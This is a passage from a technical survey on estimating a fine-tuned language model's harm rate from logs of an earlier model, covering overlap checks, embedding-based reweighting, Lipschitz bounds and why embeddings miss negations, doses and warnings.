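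Xiang and colleagues avoid a fixed radius by taking each of the target model's answers and dividing its distance to the nearest logged answer by its distance to the nearest other answer from the target model. A ratio near 1 means the log is about as close as the target model's own answers are to one another. With GPT-4 as the target on Chatbot Arena, the ratio was 0.98, and no answer had a ratio above 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers, the ratio was 5.85, and 94.2% of answers had a ratio above 2.

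The two ratios differ mainly because of the distance between the target model's own answers, which was 0.871 on Chatbot Arena and 0.163 on RewardBench 2. The distance to the nearest logged answer was similar in both cases, 0.855 and 0.955. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean that the target model's answers are as far from each other as they are from the logged answers, even when both distances are large. Xiang and colleagues present the check as support for their overlap assumption, but note that no finite sample can formally verify that assumption.

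A kernel replaces the sharp edge of the ball with weights that decrease with distance. The Gaussian kernel, for example, gives a logged answer at distance d the weight exp(−d² / 2τ²), where the bandwidth τ sets how quickly the weight falls. The evaluator adds up the weights of the logged answers around an output and counts the output as covered if the total is above zero or, more strictly, above a chosen minimum.

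The other two definitions are special cases. A ball is a uniform kernel, which gives equal weight to everything within a certain distance and none to the rest. A partition is a kernel that gives equal weight to all members of a class and none to everything else. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that graded weights have the advantage of distinguishing related answers from equivalent ones.

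### Reweighting by embedding

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, worked out when such a substitution gives the right answer. They had in mind systems such as film recommenders, which choose among thousands of items. Each item comes with an embedding e, which in their usage can be any description, such as a genre. Instead of the density ratio of the item, they use the density ratio of the description. For harm, the estimate is

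average over the log of [p(e | x) / p₀(e | x)] · h,

where p(e | x) is the probability that the target model's answer to prompt x has description e, and p₀(e | x) is the same for the logging model.

The estimate is correct on average under two conditions. The first, common embedding support, is that the logging model gives nonzero probability to every description the target model can produce. This is weaker than requiring support for every item, because an item missing from the log may share its description with items that are present. The second, "no direct effect", is that the item affects the outcome only through its description. Once the prompt and description are known, the exact wording of an answer must add no information about its expected harm.

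Saito and Joachims illustrate the gain with three items. The logging rule never chooses item 1 and chooses items 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, while the target rule chooses items 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Item 1 therefore has no usable density ratio, and item 2 has a ratio of 4. Each item can carry any of three descriptions, and items 1, 2 and 3 carry the first with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The logging rule therefore produces the first description with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30, and the target rule produces it with probability 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The ratios for the other two descriptions are about 0.56 and 1.2, so the logging rule covers all three descriptions and no weight is above 1.5.

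For text, the embedding is usually a fixed function of the string. If every string had its own vector, the density ratio of a vector would equal that of its string, and using the embedding would gain nothing. The benefit comes only from treating different strings as the same, so it depends on the condition of no direct effect.

The example of the forgotten blood-pressure tablet shows what happens when that condition fails. In its second version, the old assistant gives B ("Take it now", harm 0.5) with probability 0.25 and never gives C ("Take two tonight", harm 1). The new assistant gives B and C with probability 0.30 each. Otherwise, both give the harmless answer A. Based on the log alone, the new assistant's harm rate could be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.45.

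Suppose the description now records only whether the answer advises taking medicine tonight. B and C form one group, with a density ratio of 0.60 / 0.25 = 2.4, and the estimate is 0.25 × 2.4 × 0.5 = 0.30. The uncovered share has fallen from 0.30 to zero, so the interval has shrunk to a single number, but the true harm rate is still 0.45. The grouping has given C the harm label of B, although the log still contains no information about C.

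Saito and Joachims derive the error exactly. For every pair of items that share a description, it depends on the product of three quantities:

- how often the logging rule produces both items under that description, which is small if the description nearly identifies the item
- the difference between their expected outcomes
- the difference between their individual density ratios

If any of these is zero for every pair, the error disappears. The error is therefore always zero when the target model is identical to the logging model, however crude the description. The derivation assumes that the log covers every description. Saito and Joachims acknowledge that the assumption of no direct effect is hard to verify from logged data alone.

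In their simulations, the method helped most when there were many items. With 10,000 log entries, the mean squared error of ordinary reweighting was 1.38 times that of their estimator for 10 items and 12.38 times for 5,000. They also removed parts of a 20-part description, deliberately violating the no-direct-effect assumption. Accuracy improved at first and was best with four parts missing, because the drop in random variation outweighed the added systematic error. On data from an online fashion shop with 240 items, their estimator beat ordinary reweighting in about 80% of runs when an automatic procedure chose which parts of the description to keep. When it used all the parts, the two methods performed about the same.

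Deliberately dropping information makes sense for minimizing average error, but much less for setting an upper bound on harm. An evaluator can estimate random variation from the data and add a margin for it, but can't estimate the systematic error from the log in a comparable way. The automatic procedure avoids estimating that error because, as Saito and Joachims note, doing so is as difficult as the original evaluation problem.

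### Similar sentence support

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the kernel idea to generated text in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*. In their setting, a system chooses one of many prompts for each user, a frozen language model writes a sentence from it, and the user's reaction is the reward. They use a log of these interactions to learn a better rule for choosing prompts. Standard methods treat every prompt as a separate action, although different prompts often produce nearly the same sentence.

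Their method works with neighbourhoods of sentences instead. For a sentence s, the probability of its neighbourhood under a given rule is the average kernel weight between s and the sentences the rule produces. Similar sentence support requires every neighbourhood with nonzero probability under the new rule to also have nonzero probability under the logging rule. This condition holds whenever the logging rule could have chosen every prompt the new rule might choose, and it can also hold when the logging rule could not have chosen some of those prompts.

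Even when the condition holds, the method has three sources of systematic error:

- **Within-neighbourhood shift.** The two rules may favour different sentences inside the same neighbourhood, and those sentences may earn different rewards. Kiyohara and colleagues identify this as the dominant term.
- **Differences between overlapping neighbourhoods.** A logged sentence belongs to its neighbours' neighbourhoods as well as its own, and the weighted learning signal can vary among them.
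- **Differences between a sentence and its neighbourhood.** The method calculates the direction of learning for the neighbourhood as a whole, which may differ from the correct direction for an individual sentence.

The last of these errors does not arise when an evaluator only wants to estimate a harm rate, because that requires no learning direction. Overlap still causes an error if the density ratio varies between overlapping neighbourhoods. If the neighbourhoods form a partition, they do not overlap, and the only systematic error left is shift within neighbourhoods.

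A kernel with a wide bandwidth pools many logged sentences, which keeps the density ratios moderate and the estimate stable, but it also pools sentences with different rewards. Narrowing the bandwidth reduces all three errors but brings back the large, erratic weights that come from matching exact strings.

Kiyohara and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data, with five-dimensional vectors in place of sentences. With 1,000 candidate prompts, it learned a better rule from 500 log entries than any of four existing methods learned from 8,000. The existing methods got much worse with 500 or more prompts, but the new method did not. A Gaussian kernel was less sensitive to the choice of bandwidth than a uniform one, but still needed careful tuning when the researchers estimated neighbourhood probabilities by direct sampling.

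The synthetic reward was a linear function of the sentence vector plus noise. Nearby sentences therefore had similar expected rewards, as the method assumes. The experiment shows how much the method can gain when this assumption holds, but does not test whether it holds for real text.

The other experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and a real language model, Mistral-7B, which wrote film descriptions tailored to users. One of 1,000 prompts guided each description, and the log had 50,000 entries. On average, the new method improved reward over descriptions written without a prompt by five times as much as the other methods did. The outcome was user reward, not harm, and a simulator trained on the ratings generated it. A film description's appeal to a user may change gradually with its wording, but that is little evidence about whether the harm of medical advice does too.

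Kiyohara and colleagues also kept the language model frozen. They list this as an advantage because changing only the prompts avoids the risk that fine-tuning removes a model's safety properties. The health assistant, however, is fine-tuned, and fine-tuning can change the mix of sentences within a neighbourhood even when the prompt stays the same.

Similar sentence support is also a weak test of coverage when the kernel is Gaussian, because a Gaussian kernel is never exactly zero. Even at ten bandwidths, its weight is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Every neighbourhood therefore has positive probability under any logging rule that produces any sentence. A log consisting entirely of advice about sleep would satisfy the condition for a model that gives advice about insulin. The condition rules nothing out, just as exact-sequence support rules nothing out under a softmax, which also never assigns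 a probability of exactly zero. A uniform kernel avoids this problem because its weight is zero beyond its edge.

With a Gaussian kernel, the evaluator needs a numerical threshold. One option is to apply the coverage profile to neighbourhoods and count an output as uncovered if the density ratio of its neighbourhood is at least N. The method used to estimate this ratio should not hide poor coverage. Kiyohara and colleagues found that a trained model of neighbourhood probabilities gave more stable results than direct sampling, partly because it tends not to reproduce very small values. If the true probability is 0.00001 and the model returns 0.0001, its fitting error barely changes, but the density ratio is ten times too small. Overestimating small probabilities in this way helps stabilise learning, but it could make an uncovered output look covered.

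### When the harm changes inside a group

Within-neighbourhood shift can make an estimate badly wrong even when every group-level check gives a perfect result. Suppose a group contains all answers that advise taking a missed tablet now. Some include a necessary warning not to do so if the next dose is nearly due. For simplicity, suppose these answers are harmless and the rest are fully harmful. Both models give the group the same total probability but divide it differently between answers with and without the warning.

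| Answers in the group | Harm label | Share under logging model | Share under target model | Density ratio if kept separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the warning | 0 | 99% | 50% | 0.505 |
| Without the warning | 1 | 1% | 50% | 50 |

The group's density ratio is 1, so its logged answers keep their original weight. The estimated harm rate within the group is 1%, but the true rate is 50%. If the group makes up a fifth of the new assistant's answers, this error alone makes the overall estimate almost ten percentage points too low.

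With a larger log, the estimate would only get closer to 1%. The usual diagnostics would not reveal the error either. All the weights equal 1, so the effective sample size equals the size of the log, the average weight is 1 and the uncovered share of the group is zero. Grouping the two kinds of answer discards a distinction that reweighting cannot restore. Keeping them separate gives the correct estimate from the same log, 0.01 × 50 × 1 = 0.50.

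*Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (Betlei, 2026) analyses this error for outputs partitioned into classes. The estimator reproduces the target model's probabilities for the classes but keeps the logging model's proportions of outputs within each class. The error therefore arises only in classes where the two models' proportions differ and the outcome varies. If the proportions match within every class, the models can give the classes very different probabilities without causing this error.

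Betlei's formula also gives a bound on the error that needs no assumption about similar answers. Within each class, the models' disagreement is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to turn one model's proportions into the other's. Because harm labels lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most this disagreement averaged over the target model's classes. In the tablet example, the average disagreement and the error are both 0.49. An evaluator who can read both models' probabilities could estimate the average disagreement without harm labels by comparing each answer's density ratio with that of its class.

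The disagreement counts every difference in wording, including harmless ones. If fine-tuning changes the assistant's style, the disagreement over long answers can approach 1, which makes the bound useless. The evaluator then faces the same problem that grouping was meant to solve. Narrowing the bound requires an assumption about how harm varies within a class, for example that it changes by at most a smoothness constant L per unit of distance.

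Betlei's experiments included a simulation built from real click rates for 7,339 items. With 5,000 log entries, reweighting individual items had a typical error of 0.155, and reweighting classes reduced it to 0.087. An intermediate class size worked best with little data, and smaller classes worked better as the log grew. But when candidate systems differed only in which items they preferred within the classes, grouping averaged away those differences, and item-level reweighting ranked the candidates at least as well.

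Choosing the right class size is difficult because the error from grouping cannot be read from the log. Betlei tried several ways of estimating it from logged data, and none reliably improved on a rule based only on random variation. Estimating the error requires good data on individual items, and the items were grouped because such data was lacking.

Using a small labelled sample from the target system to choose the class size did work. Betlei admits that this is circular for a single candidate. When rewards are common, the sample estimates the target's performance better than the method it calibrates. The approach is worthwhile only if the chosen class size also suits later candidates, and in 65 of 80 trials it matched the choice that a fresh sample would have given. Betlei leaves open whether a sample of practical size would suffice when rewards are rare, as they usually are in a safety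 log, where most answers are harmless.

### What a representation may discard

The same problem arises in research on the effects of language. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) consider whether writing an email politely gets a faster reply. Polite emails may also differ from rude ones in topic or writing level, which can affect the reply time. Since nobody knows in advance which differences matter, comparing only emails with identical text seems safest.

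A polite email and a rude one can't have the same text, because the text determines whether the email is polite. Causal estimates require overlap, which means that emails with the same matched features must have some chance of being polite and some chance of being rude. When the matched feature is the entire text, the chance of being polite is always 0 or 1. Gui and Veitch call this violation of overlap "apparent" because it can disappear when the researcher matches on less. They discard the parts of the text that only reveal its politeness and keep those that also affect the outcome. They can keep as little as two numbers per email, the expected outcome if it is polite and the expected outcome if it is rude.

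Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, so that the true effect was known. A baseline that relied only on a model of the outcome produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect in 0% to 2% of runs. With the reduced representation, the intervals contained it in 57% to 87% of runs. This is still short of 95%, which they suggest may be due to imperfect predictions of the outcome.

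Zhang and Cai (2025) show in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* that overlap can also fail merely because the text contains too much detail. In their simulation, the decision to treat a patient depends on a single hidden factor, and both decisions are reasonably likely at every value of that factor. When they replace the factor with a large set of indirect text features, the estimated probabilities of treatment move towards 0 and 1, and adding more features makes this worse. They propose keeping only a small set of words that contains everything relevant to both treatment and outcome.

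In a coverage claim, the "treatment" is which model wrote the answer, and the outcome is harm. Full answers often contain enough stylistic detail to make one model much more likely than another to have written them. A representation that removes this detail can restore overlap. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off between overlap and fidelity, which is how well a representation predicts the outcome. A rich embedding usually predicts well but is more likely to produce extreme weights.

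Lin and colleagues also bound the error caused by omitted information. Its size is at most

σ · ν · C_Y · C_D.

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the outcome from the representation, and ν is the typical size of the weights, both measured as root mean squares. C_Y expresses how much the omitted information could add to the prediction of the outcome, and C_D expresses how much it could add to the weights. The researcher can estimate σ and ν from the data but has to choose C_Y and C_D.

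Applying the same form of bound to the tablet group gives a σ of about 0.1 and a ν of 1, which both look excellent. The bound would allow for the actual error of 0.49 only if the product of C_Y and C_D were at least 4.9. Nothing in the grouped data indicates such a large value, so the evaluator would need some other reason to suspect that the warning had become less common.

The representation must keep every detail that changes the expected harm of an answer to the given prompt, unless both models use that detail in the same proportions within each group. For medical advice, these details probably include the medicine, dose, timing, any negation and the conditions under which the advice applies. The representation must also keep enough of the prompt to show what the answer means, since "Yes, that's fine" may be safe after one question and dangerous after another. It can drop greetings, sentence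 order and other matters of style if they don't affect the expected harm.

In principle, the ideal representation is the expected harm itself. Answers with the same expected harm could share a group however different their wording, and no shift inside the group would matter. But an evaluator has to learn from the log which features predict harm, and the log has labels only for the logging model's answers, not the target model's. Gui and Veitch, by contrast, had outcomes for both polite and rude texts, and Zhang and Cai's test of whether they have kept enough words also needs outcomes from both groups. If the old assistant always included the warning, its presence would predict nothing in the log, and a representation trained on those labels could discard it even if fine-tuning then made it important.

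## The assumption that similar texts are similarly harmful

An evaluator who wants to use nearby answers as evidence has to limit how much harm can differ between them. The usual limit is the Lipschitz condition. Let m(t) be the expected harm label of a text t, meaning a prompt together with its answer, and let d(s, t) be the distance between texts s and t. The condition is

|m(s) − m(t)| ≤ L · d(s, t) for all texts s and t,

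where the smoothness constant L is the most that expected harm may change per unit of distance. If L is 2, two texts at a distance of 0.1 can differ in expected harm by at most 0.2.

The condition applies to expected harm, not individual labels. Khan and colleagues point out that a condition on observed outcomes would fail in any large dataset, because random noise eventually gives two very close cases different outcomes. Harm labels are also noisy when reviewers disagree about an answer.

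### The bound for an unlogged text

If t is unlogged and s is in the log, the condition implies that m(t) is at most m(s) + L · d(s, t). This holds for every logged text, so the smallest of these limits holds as well. A harm label cannot exceed 1, which gives

m(t) ≤ min{1, smallest value over logged texts s of [m(s) + L · d(s, t)]}.

In practice, the evaluator replaces m(s) with an estimate. The same argument gives a lower limit, which is the largest value of m(s) − L · d(s, t), or 0 if that is negative.

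In the example of the forgotten tablet, the log contains answer A, which is harmless, and answer B, which has harm 0.5, but never answer C ("Take two tonight"), which is fully harmful. Suppose C is at a distance of 0.30 from A and 0.10 from B, and A and B are 0.25 apart. With L = 2, A limits C's harm to 0.60 and B limits it to 0.70, so the bound is 0.60. A gives the tighter limit, even though it is farther from C, because it is less harmful than B.

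The new assistant gives answer C with probability 0.30, so C adds at most 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 to the harm rate. This lowers the upper bound from 0.45 to 0.33. But the true rate is 0.45, so this bound is wrong. B and C differ in harm by 0.5 at a distance of 0.10, so L must be at least 5. With L = 5, the limit on C's harm is 1, and the assumption no longer improves on the worst case.

### The linear program and its closed form

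This formula treats each unlogged text separately. A tighter bound might be possible if unlogged texts also limited one another, so Khan and colleagues consider all the cases at once. They use a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are linear. For an upper bound on harm, the program assigns a harm value to every case so that the uncovered cases contribute as much harm as possible, subject to three constraints:

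- any two values differ by at most L times the distance between the cases
- covered cases keep their estimated harm
- all values lie between 0 and 1

Such programs are usually slow to solve, but this one has a closed form. Suppose case 1 is covered and cases 2 and 3 are not. Case 1 limits case 2 to m(1) + L · d(1, 2), and case 2 then limits case 3 to m(1) + L · [d(1, 2) + d(2, 3)]. By the triangle inequality, this limit is never tighter than the direct one, m(1) + L · d(1, 3). Uncovered cases therefore never tighten the limits set by covered cases, and the formula for a single text solves the whole program. With n cases, this takes about n² steps, whereas a general solver could need about n⁵. For a very large log, the evaluator can use only the nearest logged text, which gives a valid but looser bound.

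The argument requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Evaluators often compare embeddings by cosine similarity, but cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) does not satisfy the inequality. If a small change is split into ten equal steps, the cosine distances of the steps add up to only about a tenth of the original distance. A Lipschitz condition in cosine distance would therefore allow almost no change in harm along a path of many small edits. The Euclidean distance between embeddings scaled to length 1 does satisfy the inequality, and it equals √(2 × cosine distance).

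Khan and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to a bound on the true harm rate, not to the rate itself. This bound is the tightest that follows from the Lipschitz condition and unlimited data on covered cases. The proof assumes that the estimated harm function satisfies the condition on covered cases and converges to the true function there, and that the sample leaves no gaps in the covered region as it grows.

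The estimates converge too slowly for standard confidence intervals. An earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues replaces each estimate with a confidence limit that holds for all cases at once. In the comparison by Khan and colleagues, it gave intervals 43% to 58% wider than a simpler method that doesn't account for error in the estimates. A company making a safety claim might accept the extra width to account for that error.

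### From patients to outputs

Khan and colleagues assume a small, fixed set of actions and measure distance between covariates, such as the characteristics of patients. They analyse one action at a time, using results from patients who received a drug to set limits on its effect in similar patients who did not. If the action is an answer string, this approach would need a log in which the same string answers several similar prompts. Nearly all long answers are unique, so the evaluator has to measure distance between prompt-answer pairs instead.

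The assumption now covers both the same drug given to similar patients and similar drugs given to the same patient. Economists sometimes have good reasons for the second kind of assumption. *Policy Learning with New Treatments* (Higbee, 2022) uses data from an experiment that offered households in rural Kenya an electricity connection at one of four prices. It puts bounds on demand at eleven untested prices by assuming that demand falls as the price rises, and falls less steeply at higher prices. The resulting policy gave an untested price to more than 97% of the population. Prices lie on a line, and economic theory predicts the direction of their effect, but there is no comparable theory for an embedding of medical advice.

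More data also helps less with free text than in the drug example. There, the old and new rules apply to the same population of patients, so a larger sample covers more of the cases relevant to both. A fine-tuned model may write answers far from anything the logging model writes, and collecting more answers from the logging model may not produce any that are closer.

The definition of an uncovered case has to change too. Khan and colleagues apply the bound where the logging rule's probability is exactly zero, which never happens under an untruncated softmax. For text, the evaluator can apply it to answers with a density ratio of at least N, which a worst-case analysis would otherwise count as fully harmful. An evaluator without access to probabilities can instead apply the bound to every answer sampled from the target model and average the results.

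### What data can show about L

Khan and colleagues tested the method on a public yeast dataset. Each of its 1,299 cases consists of eight numbers between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of four classes. An action is a guess at the class, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The target rule draws its guesses from the probabilities of a fitted model. The logging rule does the same but never makes a guess with a probability below 0.05. The researchers drew 10,000 samples of each size from these cases.

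A value of L is feasible for a sample if the estimated outcome function never changes faster than L allows. Otherwise, the linear program has no solution and the interval counts as a miss. The last three columns show how often the interval contained the true value to within 0.01.

| L | Feasible, n = 1,000 | Feasible, n = 5,000 | Feasible, n = 10,000 | Contains truth, n = 1,000 | Contains truth, n = 5,000 | Contains truth, n = 10,000 |
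|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0% | 0% | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 99.5% | 10.6% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64.6% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.2% | 91.9% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| No smoothness assumption | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that L = 1 and L = 2 are probably too small and that larger values are plausible. But L = 5 is a weak assumption. If two cases agree on seven of the eight numbers and differ by 0.2 on the eighth, L = 5 allows their expected outcomes to differ by 1, so one case's expected outcome places no limit on the other's.

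In a second experiment, using a small L of 1 made the intervals 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case ones. The data were visits to Yahoo's front page, with five numbers describing each user and a click as the outcome. Extrapolating from a fitted model without any bounds overestimated the click rate.

Khan and colleagues suggest stating the desired claim, finding the largest L for which it holds and then judging whether that value is plausible, instead of fixing L in advance. For one of the Yahoo policies, a click rate of at least 4.5% was guaranteed only if L was at most 0.5. In the tablet example, the claim that the harm rate is at most 0.35 holds only if L is at most about 2.2.

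An evaluator can use the log to show that a proposed value of L is too small. For each pair of logged texts, the evaluator divides the difference in estimated harm by the distance between the texts. L must be at least as large as the largest ratio. In the tablet example, A and B give 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, so L must be at least 2.

However, we can't confirm from the log that L = 2 is large enough, and in this example the true value is at least 5. As Khan and colleagues note, the outcome may be much less smooth where there are no data. The lower limit also depends on the fitted model, because a very smooth model can hide a steep change. Even within the covered region, a violation may not show up in a small sample. In the yeast experiment, L = 2 was feasible in nearly every sample of 5,000 but in only about a tenth of the samples of 10,000.

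The problem is worst for a very safe logging model. If every label in the log is 0, the largest ratio is also 0, so the log is compatible with L = 0, which would mean that no text can be harmful. An evaluator can get a more realistic lower limit on L by editing logged answers, for example by changing a dose or deleting "not", and having reviewers label the edited versions.

### Small distances and large differences in harm

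A changed dose, a dropped "not" or a missing warning can make a harmless answer harmful while leaving nearly all its words unchanged. If the two texts are 0.02 apart and their expected harms are 0 and 1, L must be at least 1 / 0.02 = 50. Distances this small have been measured between real embeddings.

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) compared short medical phrases using three embedding models. The models gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. The highest figure came from a model trained on medical texts, which the researchers chose for their study because it handled medical terms best. That model gave "History of diabetes" and its negation a similarity of 0.97, but gave only 0.88 to "Heart attack" and "Myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing.

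Longer texts can be even closer together. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grant funding, one saying that money "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

| Pair of texts | Embedding model | Cosine similarity | Smallest possible L if one text is harmless and the other fully harmful |
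|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence / no evidence of tumour | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Evidence / no evidence of tumour | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.87 | 8 |
| Evidence / no evidence of tumour | embeddinggemma-300m-medical | 0.96 | 25 |
| History / no history of diabetes | embeddinggemma-300m-medical | 0.97 | 33 |
| Funding sentence with one version negated | SONAR | 0.98 | 50 |

The last column uses cosine distance. In Euclidean distance, the funding sentences are 0.2 apart and the smallest possible L is 5, but the assumption is no more useful. With either distance, a harmless logged answer sets no limit on the harm of any text whose similarity to it is 0.98 or less. With L = 50 in cosine distance, the evaluator would need a harmless logged answer with a similarity of at least 0.999 to a text to keep the bound on that text's harm at 0.05.

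A similarity radius wide enough to include ordinary paraphrases will also include many negations. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a paraphrase that human raters scored 0.96 for similarity. Nine embedding models scored this pair between 0.82 and 0.95, but scored the first sentence and its negation between 0.93 and 0.97. In a larger set of sentence pairs, the models put the first sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase in almost a quarter of the cases where human raters considered the two sentences nearly equivalent.

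Embedding models can give high similarity scores to texts with opposite meanings, and this is a long-standing problem. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports preliminary results from a small set of sentences, in which negated and opposite pairs received higher similarity scores on average than pairs that experts rated as highly similar.

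Numbers are difficult for embeddings too. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, thirteen embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For four-digit numbers, they did no better than chance. The test does not measure the distance between the two answers, but it suggests that an embedding can't be relied on to show whether a dose is above or below a safe limit.

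A missing warning can even leave the embedding unchanged. Some embedding models ignore everything after a fixed number of tokens, such as 256 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in its standard configuration. If two long answers differ only in a warning near the end, they can have identical vectors and a distance of zero. In that case, no finite L satisfies the condition.

Errors written by a model can be harder to detect than errors constructed for a test. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether scores based largely on embedding similarity could identify answers that were unfaithful to a source document. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of unfaithful answers, the method flagged no faithful answers when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, but flagged all of them when the errors were real ones by ChatGPT. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, wrongly flagged 7% of faithful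 answers, but caught only 67% of the errors. An evaluator who checks smoothness only with crude, artificial errors is therefore likely to choose too small an L.

Being close to safe text in general is also little evidence that a response is safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, scored responses in two human-labeled datasets by their similarity to the average embedding of known safe responses. The comparison used prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, to keep the topic from influencing the result. The probability that a randomly chosen safe response scored higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one was between 0.457 and 0.545, depending on the dataset and embedding model, where 0.5 is chance. Scoring by response length alone gave 0.529 on one dataset and 0.595 on the other. This result does not directly test the Lipschitz bound, which uses distance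 to the nearest logged answer rather than to an average.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the assumption. It plots the embeddings of 1,024 responses to each of three safety-critical prompts. Safe and unsafe responses formed clearly separate clusters for two prompts and overlapped more for the third. The separation may partly reflect the difference between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it, which changes most of the text. The clusters also describe typical responses, whereas L depends on the steepest change in harmfulness between any two texts. A single harmful answer very close to a harmless one makes L large, even if the other 1,022 responses are well separated.

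### The cost of dimension

Even if L were known and moderate, estimating the bound could take an enormous log. To estimate expected harm at one point with an error of about ε, an evaluator can average the labels of texts within a distance of about ε / L. Reducing the noise in the labels to ε takes about 1 / ε² of them. In d dimensions, the share of texts in such a small ball shrinks in proportion to εᵈ, so the log needs about 1 / εᵈ⁺² entries. The mean squared error, ε², therefore falls in proportion to

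n^(−2/(d+2)).

Khan and colleagues prove that their estimate of the bound converges at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method can do much better in general. With d dimensions, halving the mean squared error takes 2^((d+2)/2) times as much data. That is 2⁵ = 32 times as much for the eight covariates in the yeast dataset, and 2³⁸⁵, or about 10¹¹⁶, times as much for a 768-dimensional embedding. Halving the error of the worst-case bound without a smoothness assumption takes only twice as much data, because that bound does not depend on harm at any particular point.

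Even with perfect labels, the method would need logged texts close to the points that determine the bound. Khan and colleagues' limit on the part of the squared error due to distance from logged texts falls in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of logged texts and d is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, halving that limit takes 2³⁸⁴ times as much data.

One reply is that texts do not fill all 768 dimensions. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions needed to describe how the points vary, can be much lower. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimates it for 10,000 Wikipedia texts, using embedding models that take an instruction describing the task. The models had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 11 to 37 with instructions for classification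 or clustering, and 32 to 81 with instructions for search or for judging similarity.

Variations on a single text may have even fewer dimensions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension of model-written variations of medical abstracts at 10 to 21 for Mistral-7B and 4 to 32 for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the sampling temperature. These ranges are consistent with Xiang and colleagues' work on Chatbot Arena, where the number of neighbours grew as roughly the 24th power of the radius.

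| Dimension | Increase in data needed to halve the mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 times |
| 8 | 32 times |
| 24 | 8,192 times |
| 37 | about 740,000 times |
| 81 | about 3 trillion times |
| 768 | about 10¹¹⁶ times |

The reply is therefore partly right. If the intrinsic dimension determines the rate, as it does for some standard regression methods, the amount of data needed is far below the nominal figure. But with 24 dimensions, a log would still have to grow from 10,000 answers to about 82 million to halve the error. Khan and colleagues' proof also does not cover this case, because it assumes that the data fill the whole space.

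Estimates of intrinsic dimension are also uncertain. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cautions that they are sensitive to the choice of embedding and that different estimators measure different things. An embedding may also have few dimensions because it drops details. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that one model kept most of its classification performance with only two of its 3,584 dimensions, while performance on search and similarity fell more quickly as they removed dimensions. Two dimensions may be enough to tell a positive review from a negative one, but they are unlikely to record a dose. Removing the detail that makes an answer harmful lowers the dimension but increases L.

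### Weaker assumptions

**Smoothness with exceptions.** A single pair of close texts can ruin a condition that must hold everywhere. The evaluator could instead assume that in each neighbourhood, at most a share e of the target model's answers exceed the smooth bound b. The average harm there is then at most

(1 − e) · b + e.

With b = 0.02 and e = 0.01, this is about 0.03. Adding one dangerous answer that the model almost never gives would hardly change the result.

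The share e must be the target model's, while the log can only help estimate the logging model's share. Fine-tuning can shift a model's answers within a neighbourhood, as in the earlier example where the share without a necessary warning rose from 1% to 50%. If the evaluator can show that fine-tuning makes no answer more than R times as common within its neighbourhood, then e is at most R times the logging model's share. In the warning example, R is about 50, so the bound on e would be 50%.

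**Hölder continuity** replaces the Lipschitz bound L · d with C · dᵅ, where C is a constant and the exponent α is between 0 and 1. This allows harm to change more abruptly over short distances. With α = 0.5, a full change in harm at a distance of 0.02 requires C to be at least about 7, instead of an L of 50. The smaller constant doesn't make the bound tighter, because both bounds reach 1 at a distance of 0.02 from a harmless text, and the Hölder bound is looser at shorter distances. At 0.005, for example, it allows a harm of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

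The closed form still holds under Hölder continuity for exponents α up to 1, contrary to what Khan and colleagues state, because dᵅ also satisfies the triangle inequality and can replace d in their argument. Estimation does become harder when α is below 1. At the standard rate for Hölder functions, halving the mean squared error in eight dimensions takes 512 times as much data when α = 0.5, compared with 32 times as much when α = 1.

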